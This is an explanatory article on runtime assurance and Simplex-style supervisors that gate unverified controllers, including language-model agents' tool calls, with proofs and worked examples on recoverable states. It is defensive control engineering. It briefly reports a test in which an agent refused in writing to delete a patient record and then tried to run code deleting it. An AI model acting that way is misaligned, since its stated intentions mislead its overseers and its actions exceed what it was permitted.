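# Verified supervisors around unverified learned policies, and the assumption that the system can always recover

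## A supervisor, an untrusted policy and a fallback

Runtime assurance is a method for using a controller that nobody can prove safe. The controller runs the system while a small trusted program monitors it and can switch to a simpler behaviour before something goes wrong. The method comes from aerospace and industrial control, and engineers have applied it to aircraft, spacecraft, road vehicles and robot arms. In 2026 several research groups proposed it for software agents that run on large language models, which raises the question of how much of the original safety guarantee still holds for them.

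An incident over Arizona on 6 May 2016 illustrates the method. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how a student pilot blacked out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out the altitude and then the command to pull up, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover, but neither had any effect. *Automation saves another pilot*, a report from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, says the F-16 was diving upside down, 55 degrees nose-down and in full afterburner. At about the third radio call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which had reached the Air Force's F-16 fleet in September 2014,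 took over the controls. It rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and had the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The arrangement has three parts. The *policy* is the unverified component that chooses the actions. Here it was a human being, but in the cases that follow it is a neural network trained on data. The *supervisor* is a small trusted component that checks the state of the system, or the action the policy proposes, and decides whether the policy may proceed. In the F-16, it calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground. The *fallback* is the behaviour that takes over when the supervisor intervenes, in this case the roll and the pull-up. The voice warning and the instructor had also detected the danger, but neither could operate the controls. Control engineers usually call the policy the advanced or primary controller, and the fallback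 the baseline, backup or safe controller.

### From factory upgrades to a general principle

The Simplex design, the best-known version of this arrangement, began as a way to change the software of a running plant without stopping the plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a better way to run a process. The department never got to use it, because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to modify that code had brought down the whole process.

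The standard protection at the time was to run the same software on several computers and let the majority decide. Sha and his co-authors point out that this creates an "upgrade paradox". If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old majority outvotes them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Simplex avoids the paradox by not requiring the computers to agree. The old and new controllers may give different outputs as long as both satisfy the same safety requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin can both keep passengers alive. To demonstrate this, the team used a personal computer to balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over without constant correction, and invited the audience to insert bugs into the control software while it ran. The bugs could not degrade the balancing. Seto,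 Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, then applied the design to a standard chip manufacturing process.

Lui Sha presented this engineering approach as a principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, summarizes it as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. Foo's lecture slides on Sha's article already give neural networks as an example of the hard-to-verify technology that belongs on the high-performance side.

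Sha gives a simple example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, using a fast, unverified sorting program and a slow, verified one. A verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any. When the fast program finishes, the wrapper checks once that the list is in order. If the check fails, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the items instead. The system therefore always returns a correctly sorted list, whatever is wrong with the fast program, and Sha notes that the proof would hold even if a person did the sorting. Designers must verify that faults in the fast program cannot corrupt the wrapper or the slow program, that the trusted parts run on time, and that those parts work correctly despite the faults the designers have allowed for.

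Sorting is easy to supervise because the wrapper can check the finished result before anyone uses it. The result of a command to an aircraft's control surfaces can't be checked in advance, and often nobody can say whether the command is correct. Sha proposes an easier check, which is whether the simple controller could still handle the state that the command would produce. If it could, the supervisor allows the command without knowing whether it is correct. The Boeing 777 follows this pattern. Its normal flight software was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used control laws from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the old laws can handle.

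This also explains why engineers can verify a supervisor when they cannot verify the policy. A proof takes more work when it has to cover more cases. A policy that flies well must balance safety against speed, fuel, comfort and the purpose of the flight, while the supervisor only has to handle safety. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof therefore gets no harder as the policy grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the policy changes. Testing the policy is a poor substitute because commercial aviation reserves the term "extremely improbable" for events with a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, and a single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly a billion hours. Even so, Hobbs and colleagues intend the method to add confidence, not to justify letting any policy whatsoever fly the aircraft.

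### What "verified" covers

A supervisor is verified if somebody has proved that its code meets a specification, given a model of the world in which the code runs. The specification states precisely what the code must do, and the model describes how the world behaves, such as how an aircraft responds to its controls. The proof settles only the question of verification, which is whether engineers built the system right. They treat validation, which is whether they built the right system, and the fit between model and reality as separate questions.

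Errors can therefore enter on either side of a flawless proof. If a ground-collision avoidance system relies on a terrain map that shows a ridge 300 feet lower than it really is, the code can do exactly what was proved and the aircraft can still hit the ridge. Hobbs and colleagues note that real systems deviate from their models, and that a significant deviation invalidates guarantees derived from the model. Designers can build a margin of error into the model so that the proof holds for any deviation within that margin.

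The specification can also be wrong. In the sorting example, a wrapper that checked only whether the returned list was in order would accept an empty list, because an empty list counts as sorted. Sha's wrapper avoids this problem because it also forbids deleting items. But a person had to think of that requirement, and a proof about the weaker specification would still have succeeded.

### Language-model agents and tool calls

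A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when the surrounding software lets it act. The model receives a goal in plain language, then issues *tool calls* and reads the results until the job is done. A tool call is a structured request that names an operation and its details, such as "send email" with a recipient and a message, and ordinary software carries it out. Agents now use tool calls to send email, move money, edit files and operate other programs, as Ray notes in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026). The tool call is also an obvious point for a supervisor to intervene. A *gate* is a check on a call before it takes effect, and a *shield* is a supervisor that blocks or replaces single actions at such a point.

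The main reason for borrowing the older designs is that new versions of the untrusted component arrive faster than anyone can check them, a problem Sha's factory managers would have recognized. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, observe that developers replace the model behind an agent within months, so a safety argument about one model is obsolete almost as soon as it is written. A safety argument about the gate can remain valid after the model is replaced. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that, under their assumptions, the bound on the probability of a violation stays the same even if somebody swaps the model for a hostile one in the middle of a run.

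Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that nobody can completely specify or analyse the behaviour of systems that use foundation models at the level of the model, and they put a Simplex layer around models in vehicles and drones. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) stress in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that harm often builds up over a series of steps, each acceptable by itself. Filters that judge one output at a time miss this gradual harm, whereas robotics has long dealt with whole trajectories.

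Baheri and Wei tested one filter in front of seven controllers, six of them built on open-weight language models, and recorded no unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes. If the episodes were independent, that count alone would rule out failure rates above roughly 0.3 percent, but not lower ones. Stronger assurance has to come from the proof, which depends on its assumptions. One of them is that a handful of true-or-false facts, chosen by an engineer, captures everything about the situation that matters for safety.

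Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, call the transfer "non-trivial" because agents fail through lapses in reasoning, malformed tool calls and unprogrammed loops rather than hardware faults or explicit errors of logic. In one of their test runs, a model refused in writing to delete a patient's record "just for fun", then repeatedly read the database file and finally tried to run code that would remove the record. In another, a model calculated the correct average from a spreadsheet but kept recomputing it until it ran out of turns. The study used only four tasks and models from 2024 or earlier, so it does not show how often current agents fail in these ways. It does give a reason for the supervisor to check the tool call itself and put little weight on what the model has written about its intentions.

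Ray says the difficulty is partly that traditional enforcement assumes the supervisor can tell for certain whether an action breaks a rule. A program can enforce a daily cap on payments by adding up the amounts, but it cannot be certain whether an email breaks a rule against sending personal information to strangers, because some fallible judge has to decide what counts as personal information. Ray adds that agents' actions may be irreversible, that they carry data of unlimited variety, and that text from untrusted sources can steer what an agent proposes. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which adapts the idea to agents that change cloud infrastructure, therefore offers only probabilistic assurance about whether a change makes sense. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) warns that blocking an unsafe action can leave the agent with no principled way to recover.

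### A database job with three rules

Suppose, for example, that an online shop asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server. The agent freezes orders so that the data stop changing, copies the data, switches the shop to the copy, deletes the original, and emails the customers about the move. Each step takes one or more tool calls. The copy may be incomplete without any warning, because a transfer that skips 400 of 50,000 records can still end with a success message.

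The owner sets three safety rules:

- The move loses no customer record.
- Orders stay frozen for at most 30 minutes.
- No customer receives a false statement.

The rules conflict. If the copy has gaps, the original is the only complete set of records, and deleting it makes the loss permanent. An email telling all customers that their accounts have moved safely would be false for 400 of them. Comparing the two databases record by record would reveal the gap, but it would use up some of the 30 minutes, which have already started.

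In this job the language model is the policy. The supervisor would be a short program between the model and its tools, with its own access to the clock and to both databases. An obvious fallback would be to reopen orders on the original database and call the owner.

### The guarantee as an argument

The owner would like a guarantee that the three rules hold whatever the agent proposes. The argument for that guarantee has five premises.

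1. **The possible actions are known.** The designers have listed every way in which the policy can change the world, and every such action passes the supervisor first. Wan and colleagues call the second half of this the no-bypass rule. An administrator's password left in a file where the agent can read it would break it.
2. **The supervisor sees the relevant state.** For the shop this includes how long orders have been frozen, which records the copy contains, and whether the statements in a draft email are true.
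3. **The supervisor predicts consequences correctly.** Given the state and a proposed action, it works out what could follow. In the F-16 this was a matter of flight physics and terrain. In the shop it depends on how databases, servers and email systems respond.
4. **A safe fallback exists.** Some behaviour keeps every rule once it takes over. Baheri and Wei assume an action called HALT, which hands control to a human and ends the episode safely from any state in which the harm has not already happened.
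5. **The switch comes before recovery is impossible.** A pull-up needs height, and a supervisor that waits until the height is gone has a fallback in name only.

The conclusion follows from these premises one action at a time. The job starts in a state from which the fallback can keep all three rules. The supervisor works out where each action the agent proposes could lead. If the fallback could still keep the rules from there, the action goes ahead, and the job is again in a state like the one it started from. Otherwise the supervisor refuses the action, and the fallback takes over while it can still keep the rules. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent chose its proposal, so the owner could replace the language model and keep the guarantee, provided all five premises still held.

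## Recoverable states

The argument for the guarantee depends on what control engineers call *recoverable* states, from which the fallback can still keep every rule. A state is *allowed* if it breaks no rule at the moment, regardless of what may follow. A supervisor that checks only whether the present state is allowed may let the policy continue until no fallback can prevent a violation.

Designers often write a safety rule as a quantity that must not fall below zero. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. The quantity is the distance between them in metres minus 30, and the rule allows every state in which it is zero or more. This includes states in which the second aircraft is just over 30 metres away but closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time, so a violation is certain to follow. As *Safe Value Functions*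 (2021) points out, telling a controller to avoid failure at each step is not enough, because the controller can reach a state in which no available action avoids failure.

### A car and a wall

The simplest worked example in Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial is a car driving straight at a wall. The driver can change the car's speed by at most 1 unit per unit of time. The state consists of the distance *d* to the wall and the speed *v* towards it. The only rule is that the car must not go past the wall, so every state with *d* ≥ 0 is allowed.

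Under full braking the car needs *v* units of time to stop. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so it covers a distance of *v*²/2. It stops in time if *d* is at least *v*²/2, or in other words if

2*d* ≥ *v*².

Suppose the car is 8 units from the wall, so 2*d* is 16. At speed 3, *v*² is 9, and the car stops after 4.5 units with 3.5 to spare. Speed 4 is the limit, because *v*² is then 16 and the car stops exactly at the wall. At speed 5, the car needs 12.5 units to stop, so even with the brakes fully on, it hits the wall after two units of time, still moving at speed 3. The crash is already certain when the car is 8 units away, but a supervisor that checked only for contact with the wall would report nothing wrong until the impact.

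If the car is standing still or moving away, every position in front of the wall is recoverable.

### Invariance and the largest safe region

The formula works because full braking keeps the car in the region that the formula describes. The margin 2*d* − *v*² stays constant while the car brakes. The distance shrinks at rate *v*, so 2*d* falls at rate 2*v*. The speed falls at rate 1, so *v*² also falls at rate 2*v*. A car that starts braking at distance 8 and speed 3 has a margin of 7, and still has a margin of 7 when it stops 3.5 units from the wall.

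A region is *forward invariant* under a controller if every path that starts in the region stays in it for as long as that controller operates. Invariance depends on both the system and the controller. If the driver holds the speed constant instead of braking, the margin falls at rate 2*v* and the car soon leaves the region.

A region is *control invariant* if at least one controller can keep the system inside it. The largest control-invariant region within the allowed states is the *viability kernel*. From any state outside it, no controller can prevent a violation. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls it the maximal safe set and computes it for a model of a car on a race track. The region shrinks inwards from the edges of the track as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

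For the car and the wall, the states with 2*d* ≥ *v*² make up the viability kernel, since nothing stops the car sooner than full braking. But a supervisor can use only the fallback its designers gave it. The *recoverable region* of a fallback contains the states from which that fallback keeps every rule, and it can be much smaller than the viability kernel. Suppose the designers chose a fallback that brakes at half strength, to make stops gentler for the passengers. The car then needs a distance of *v*² to stop. At distance 8 and speed 3 it needs 9 units and hits the wall, although full braking would have stopped it in time.

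The definition doesn't limit how long the fallback may take to succeed. Yang, Islam and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* that, in general, nobody can know in advance how long a fallback needs to overcome the system's momentum towards an unsafe state. By momentum they mean more than physical motion. In the shop, a queue of emails waiting to go out would be an example. If the fallback stops the agent but leaves the queue running, a false email may still reach customers an hour later.

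### Computing the region in advance

Designers can compute the safe region before the system runs. One standard method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, lays a grid over all combinations of the state variables and gives each point a starting value equal to its current margin of safety, which for the car is the distance to the wall. The computer then goes through the grid repeatedly, setting each point's value to the smaller of its own margin and the best value that any available action could reach in the next step. When the values stop changing, each one is the smallest margin that the best possible controller would ever have from that point on. A negative value means that a violation is unavoidable. At distance 8, the value is 3.5 for speed 3 and −4.5 for speed 5.

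The supervisor then only has to look up the current state, which is fast, but building the table is slow. With 100 grid values per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and five need 10 billion. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), this growth typically limits the method to five or six variables, and even small problems take seconds to minutes.

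The database job combines a running clock with discrete modes, such as "orders frozen" and "shop switched". According to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026), the computation needed for such systems grows with the square of the number of modes. Computing the exact region is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can do it in every case. Ten yes-or-no facts about the job would give 1,024 modes and about a million pairs of modes, which a computer could handle with a single clock. It could not handle a separate mode for every possible content of 50,000 customer records, so an engineer would have to choose a few facts to represent the rest.

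Yang, Islam and their co-authors look for a *barrier certificate*, which needs less computation than exploring the states one by one. This is a formula whose value is positive in every unsafe state and can never rise from zero or below to a positive value while the fallback is in control. If such a formula exists, the fallback can never take the system from a state where the value is zero or below to an unsafe state. Optimization software searches for the formula, and a separate logic program then checks it, because rounding errors in the search can produce a false certificate. Hobbs and colleagues warn that regions found in advance are often far smaller than the largest possible one.

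In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) define a language-model agent's maximal safe set over its internal summary of what it has observed. Their examples include a shopping assistant that must keep a user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. A purchase can leave the balance above that level but make a later shortfall unavoidable. No grid could cover all the texts such an agent might read, so they train a language model to estimate the margin. This gives an estimate of the safe set, without a proof.

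### Simulating the fallback

The alternative is to test individual states while the system runs instead of computing the whole region. The supervisor simulates the fallback from the state being tested and checks that the path breaks no rule and ends in a *backup set*. This is a region, usually small, in which the designers have already proved that the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the car, it consists of all states in which the car is not past the wall and not moving towards it. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup set may be a group of circles in which it can loiter, and a spacecraft can use a set of safe orbits.

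From distance 8 at speed 3, the simulated car stops after three time units and is then in the backup set, so the state is recoverable. From the same distance at speed 5, the car passes the wall after two time units and the test fails.

The length of the simulation is the supervisor's *look-ahead*. With a look-ahead of only two units of time, the car that started at speed 3 is still moving towards the wall at speed 1 when the simulation ends. The supervisor would have to treat the state as unrecoverable, although the fallback could have handled it. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that a longer look-ahead enlarges the region the supervisor can certify, and that a look-ahead of zero leaves only the backup set.

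Simulation takes computing time at every decision, when time may be short. Hobbs and colleagues add that long predictions are more sensitive to noise, and that a simulation checks only a finite number of moments, so it can miss a brief violation between them. They also say simulation is easier to adapt than a precomputed region, because engineers only need to update the simulation when the surroundings change. Designers can combine the methods by verifying a larger backup set in advance, which shortens the simulation at run time.

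Kim and colleagues also point out that the supervisor can intervene unnecessarily because its test checks only whether the fallback could keep the system safe, not what the policy would have done. For example, if the fallback can only brake, the supervisor will intervene before it is too late to brake, even when the driver is about to steer safely round the obstacle.

### A water tank with a growing region

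The region that engineers can prove recoverable is usually smaller than the region that is actually recoverable. *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this gap with an example of two water tanks and presents a method for narrowing it while the system runs.

A pipe 0.2 metres above the floor connects two tanks. A controller sets the flow of water into the left tank, and water drains constantly out of the right one. The water level in each tank must stay at or below 0.8 metres. If the level in the right tank falls below 0.12 metres, the controller must bring it back to at least 0.3 metres within 30 units of time. The fallback is a simple controller that opens the inflow when the right tank is below 0.35 metres and closes it when the left tank is above 0.7 metres.

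Under the refill rule, whether a state is recoverable depends on both the water levels and how long a level has been too low. A level of 0.1 metres in the right tank may be recoverable just after the drop but not 29 time units later. The state description must therefore include a clock that starts when the level falls too low. The shop's 30-minute limit on frozen orders needs a clock for the same reason.

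The team began with a small range of starting levels, between 0.35 and 0.45 metres on the left and between 0.25 and 0.35 metres on the right. Their software computed every state the fallback could lead to from there, until it found no new ones, and confirmed that none broke a rule. These states formed the known recoverable region. Many other states were also recoverable, but the proof did not cover them, partly because such software deliberately overestimates where the system might go, and these overestimates add up over time.

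Next the team ran the tanks for 500 control cycles with each of three unverified controllers. One never let any water in, one let it in constantly at twice the fallback's rate, and one mostly let in none but occasionally added a random amount. Whenever a controller proposed an action leading outside the known region, the software tried to prove that the fallback could cope with the new state. If the proof succeeded, the software allowed the action and added the new state to the region, along with every state the fallback would lead to from there. If the proof failed, the fallback took over. The region therefore grew towards the states that each controller tended to reach. This did not weaken the guarantee, because every addition had its own proof.

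Maderbacher and colleagues measured computing time on a harder problem, a simulated racing car. On a desktop computer, the first region took about 20 minutes to compute, each added proof took less than a second, and a check without a new proof took about 10 milliseconds. The software could try to prove a larger block of states at once, but larger blocks more often contained a state for which the proof failed. When the team made the blocks four times as wide, additions fell from 2,945 to 803, but the fallback took over 268 times instead of 123.

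### Recoverable and reversible

An action is *reversible* if somebody can restore what it changed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies agents' actions as effect-free, reversible, compensable or irreversible. Recoverability instead concerns whether the fallback can keep the rules from now on, which it may be able to do without restoring anything.

Sending an email to the shop's customers is irreversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) list three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A delivered email fails the last requirement, but if it is accurate, it breaks no rule and the shop can carry on safely.

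Freezing orders is the opposite case. The agent can lift the freeze at any time, so the action is reversible. But suppose restoring service takes 10 minutes. A fallback that starts at minute 20 reopens orders at minute 30, just within the limit, while one that starts at minute 25 reopens them too late, at minute 35. After minute 20 the state is no longer recoverable, although the freeze is as easy to lift as before and nobody has broken a rule yet. The remaining minutes correspond to the car's distance from the wall, and the 10 minutes to its braking distance.

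Reversing an action can even cause the violation. Waghmare and Sufi tested an agent's tool for creating a database table. Another user later added a row to the new table. Deleting the table restored the database to exactly its state before the agent acted, but destroyed the other user's row. In their tests on text files, restoring a saved copy erased a colleague's later edit every time.

Later actions may also depend on the one that the fallback reverses. *DART* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that proposes meeting times from an outdated calendar and then sends invitations. The software can roll back and rerun the first step, but the invitations have already gone out and may be for a time that conflicts with the corrected calendar. Similarly, if the shop's email announced that accounts were now on the new server, a rollback would make the announcement false for anyone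 who opened it afterwards.

### The database job under two fallbacks

The shop's owner could choose between two simple fallbacks. Under *stop*, the supervisor blocks all further tool calls and leaves everything as it is. Under *scripted rollback*, a fixed program takes the shop offline at once, copies any new records back to the original database, connects the shop to the original and reopens orders. In this example, the script takes 10 minutes, the 30-minute limit applies to each freeze separately, and orders reopen when the agent switches the shop to the copy.

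| Stage of the job | Stop | Scripted rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the freeze | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Orders frozen, copying under way | Not recoverable, because nobody reopens orders | Recoverable until minute 20 |
| Shop open on a complete copy, original kept | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Shop open on a copy that lacks 400 records, original kept | Not recoverable, because the shop will tell some customers that they have no account | Recoverable until the first such message |
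| Original deleted, copy complete | Recoverable | Not recoverable, because the script has no database to return to |
| Original deleted, accurate email sent | Recoverable | Not recoverable, for the same reason |
| Original deleted, copy incomplete | Rule already broken | Rule already broken |

Neither fallback is better at every stage. Stopping is the worst response during the freeze and the right one after a successful deletion. At that point the rollback script would take a working shop offline and have no original to reconnect. Whether a stage of the job is recoverable therefore depends on the fallback. Pandya and colleagues make a related point about guardrails that simply refuse to act, with the example of an agent that stops steering a car as it approaches an obstacle.

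The table also depends on what the script does. Google Cloud's database migration guide notes that engineers can abandon a failed migration before the switch without affecting the original database. After the switch, customers start changing the copy. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that pointing an application back to the old database loses every change made on the new one. A script without the copy-back step would therefore break the first rule as soon as a new customer registered. Google Cloud's guide treats copying the changes back as a second migration, with significant downtime unless engineers have prepared it in advance, so the assumed 10 minutes may be optimistic for a shop that hasn't.

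Between minutes 20 and 30 of the freeze, neither fallback works, but a violation is not yet certain. Suppose the copy is complete at minute 22 and the switch takes three minutes, so finishing the switch would reopen orders at minute 25. This state is in the viability kernel but outside the recoverable regions of both fallbacks. A supervisor with only these two fallbacks must start the rollback by minute 20 and abandon a job that would have succeeded. If the designers added "finish the switch" as a fallback, the supervisor could wait longer, provided it could confirm that the copy was complete.

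Preparation can also enlarge the recoverable region. AWS describes a database migration method called "fall forward", in which engineers set up a third database as a replica of the original and update it with every change made to the new one. They can then switch to the third database if the new one fails. If the replica is complete, a rollback script that uses it still works after the agent has deleted the original.

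## The switching condition and the proof behind it

A supervisor usually checks the system at intervals, and the policy can do a lot between two checks. If the supervisor waited until the system reached the edge of its recoverable region, the system would often be past the edge by the next check. The *switching condition*, the test that decides when the fallback takes over, therefore has to trigger early enough to allow for the gap between checks. In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) worked out how early that is and proved that the system then stays safe whatever the policy does.

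SOTER is a programming framework for robots. Its main test case was a drone patrolling a city with a ready-made flight controller. The controller was designed for speed, so it overshot on fast manoeuvres and sometimes hit obstacles. SOTER gives each unverified component a module with five parts: the policy, a fallback, a supervisor that runs every *D* seconds, a *safe set* of states, and a smaller *safer set* inside it.

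At each check the supervisor applies this rule:

- If the policy is in control and some possible sequence of actions could take the system out of the safe set within 2*D* seconds, the fallback takes over.
- If the fallback is in control and the state is in the safer set, the policy gets control back.
- Otherwise nothing changes.

"Possible" covers everything the policy could physically do, however unlikely. The supervisor never asks what the policy intends.

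### The conditions and the theorem

The rule works only if the module meets four conditions.

- **Timing.** The supervisor runs every *D* seconds, and the policy and the fallback each run at least that often. Both control the same outputs, so the fallback can take over everything the policy was doing.
- **Safety of the fallback.** From any state in the safe set, the fallback keeps the system in the safe set forever.
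- **Liveness of the fallback.** From any state in the safe set, the fallback eventually brings the system into the safer set and keeps it there for at least *D* seconds.
- **Room in the safer set.** From any state in the safer set, no sequence of actions can take the system out of the safe set within 2*D* seconds.

The second condition means that the safe set has to lie inside the fallback's recoverable region, so it can't simply be the set of allowed states. For the car with full braking as its fallback, the safe set is the region where 2*d* ≥ *v*².

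The theorem is that if one of two statements is true at the start, one of them is true at every later moment. The first is that the fallback is in control and the state is in the safe set. The second is that the policy is in control and nothing it could do in the next *D* seconds would take the system out of the safe set. Either statement implies that the system is in the safe set now. Desai and colleagues prove the theorem by considering a single check and showing, in four cases, that one of the statements holds until the next check.

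1. **The fallback keeps control.** It never leaves the safe set, by the second condition.
2. **The fallback hands control to the policy.** The state is in the safer set, so the system will stay in the safe set for 2*D* seconds whatever the policy does. The next check comes after *D* seconds, when at least *D* seconds of that time remain.
3. **The policy keeps control.** The supervisor has just confirmed that no action can cause a departure within 2*D* seconds. Again at least *D* seconds remain at the next check.
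4. **The policy loses control to the fallback.** The supervisor has found a possible departure within 2*D* seconds. But the second statement was true until this moment, so the departure is at least *D* seconds away. The fallback runs at least once in that time, and from then on it keeps the system in the safe set.

The last case explains why the look-ahead is 2*D*. Danger may arise just after a check, and the supervisor won't detect it for almost *D* seconds. The fallback also runs only once every *D* seconds, so its first command may take another *D* seconds to arrive. With a look-ahead of only *D*, the supervisor could leave the policy in control at one check, and by the next the system could be at the edge of the safe set, with no time left for the fallback to act.

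The proof doesn't use the liveness condition, which only ensures that control returns to the learned policy. A fallback that landed the drone and left it on the ground forever would satisfy the theorem.

### The car, with a clock

The car from the previous section is 8 units from the wall and moving towards it at speed 3. Its speed can change by at most 1 unit per second. The policy's worst action is to accelerate towards the wall as hard as possible.

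Suppose the supervisor checks every half second and so looks one second ahead. After one second of full acceleration, the car would be moving at speed 4. Its average speed over that second would be 3.5, so it would be 4.5 units from the wall. Since 2*d* would be 9 and *v*² would be 16, the car could no longer stop in time, so the supervisor must switch now.

The switch happens in time. If the policy accelerates for another half second before the fallback's first command arrives, the car reaches speed 3.5 at distance 6.375. Since *v*² is 12.25, which is less than 2*d* at 12.75, full braking stops the car a quarter of a unit from the wall.

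With more frequent checks the policy may continue from the same state:

| Time between checks | Look-ahead | Worst-case speed | Worst-case distance | 2*d* | *v*² | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1 s | 4 | 4.5 | 9 | 16 | Switch |
| 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 3.5 | 6.375 | 12.75 | 12.25 | Continue |
| 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 3.2 | 7.38 | 14.76 | 10.24 | Continue |

In general, full acceleration for *t* seconds from speed *v* reduces the margin 2*d* − *v*² by 4*vt* + 2*t*². At distance 8, a supervisor that checks every half second lets the policy drive at up to about 2.2 units per second. One that checks every tenth of a second allows about 3.6, and the physical limit is 4. Infrequent checks therefore reduce performance, even if the policy never acts dangerously.

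Hobbs and colleagues describe a simpler switching condition, in which the fallback takes over when the margin falls below a small fixed buffer. Their printed inequality is reversed, but the text around it is clear. A fixed buffer has to cover the fastest possible loss of margin. With checks every half second, the car needs a margin of 18 at speed 4 but only 6 at speed 1, so a buffer large enough for fast driving makes the fallback take over far too early in slow driving.

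The calculation works for anything that runs down at a limited rate. For the drone's battery, Desai and colleagues take the current charge and subtract the most that any command could use in 2*D* seconds. The system switches if the remainder might not be enough to land from the drone's greatest height. They define the safe set as any charge above zero. Taken literally, this breaks their second condition, because a drone high in the air with 1 percent left cannot land. The switching test makes up for this by reserving enough charge for the landing.

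The time left in the shop's freeze on orders shrinks in the same way. The scripted rollback must start by minute 20. If the supervisor checks every minute, it looks two minutes ahead, so it lets the agent continue at minute 18 and switches to the rollback at minute 19. If it checks every five minutes, it has to switch at minute 15.

### When the fallback runs late

Desai and colleagues tested the drone software in simulation for 104 hours, over about 1,500 kilometres of flight. The fallback took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, and the policy was in control more than 96 percent of the time. The protected drone took 14 seconds on a short course. The policy alone took 10 seconds but sometimes collided, and the fallback alone took 24.

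The drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash the supervisor had switched correctly, but the computer had not run the fallback in time. The simulation used ordinary operating-system timers, which do not guarantee that a program runs by a deadline. The crashes don't contradict the theorem, because its timing condition was not met. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes, but they had not yet tried one.

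A timing condition is easy to overlook, even in a written proof. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) puts the Simplex argument in a form that a computer can check. The designer has to prove that the system starts in a suitable state, that every run of the policy between checks ends either with the switching condition still satisfied or in a state the fallback can handle, and that the fallback keeps the system safe from such a state onward. The proof treats the policy as a black box, apart from a limit on what it can do.

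The NASA team applied this to a car that starts from rest and must stop before a line. They report that trying to prove the example was crucial in discovering that the time between checks needed an upper limit. If the line is 16 units away and the car can accelerate or brake at 1 unit per second per second, their limit is 4 seconds. After 4 seconds of full acceleration, the car has covered 8 units and reached a speed of 4 units per second, and it needs all 8 remaining units to stop.

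### Handing control back

Returning control to the policy doesn't affect the safety proof as long as the state is in the safer set, but it can make the system work badly. Suppose the fallback starts braking at distance 8 and speed 3, with checks every half second. After two seconds the car is moving at speed 1, is 4 units from the wall, and has entered the safer set, so the policy gets control back. If the policy then accelerates as hard as it can, the supervisor has to switch to the fallback again half a second later. Control can keep alternating like this all the way to the wall, without the car hitting it.

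Hobbs and colleagues note that such rapid switching can wear out machinery, interrupt other components and make the ride unpleasant. They distinguish *unlatched* supervisors, which return control as soon as the switching condition no longer holds, from *latched* ones, which wait for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular state or a human operator's decision. The F-16's ground-collision system is latched and holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. In their drone experiments, Desai and colleagues chose the largest safer set that their conditions allow, which makes the design effectively unlatched. A smaller safer set would reduce the switching but leave the slow fallback in control for longer.

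Assuming the worst also causes more needless interventions, such as a switch at speed 3 when the driver was about to brake. Pilots dislike these, and Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, the designers decided not to count an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A supervisor with slow checks or a large safety buffer will miss this narrow window.

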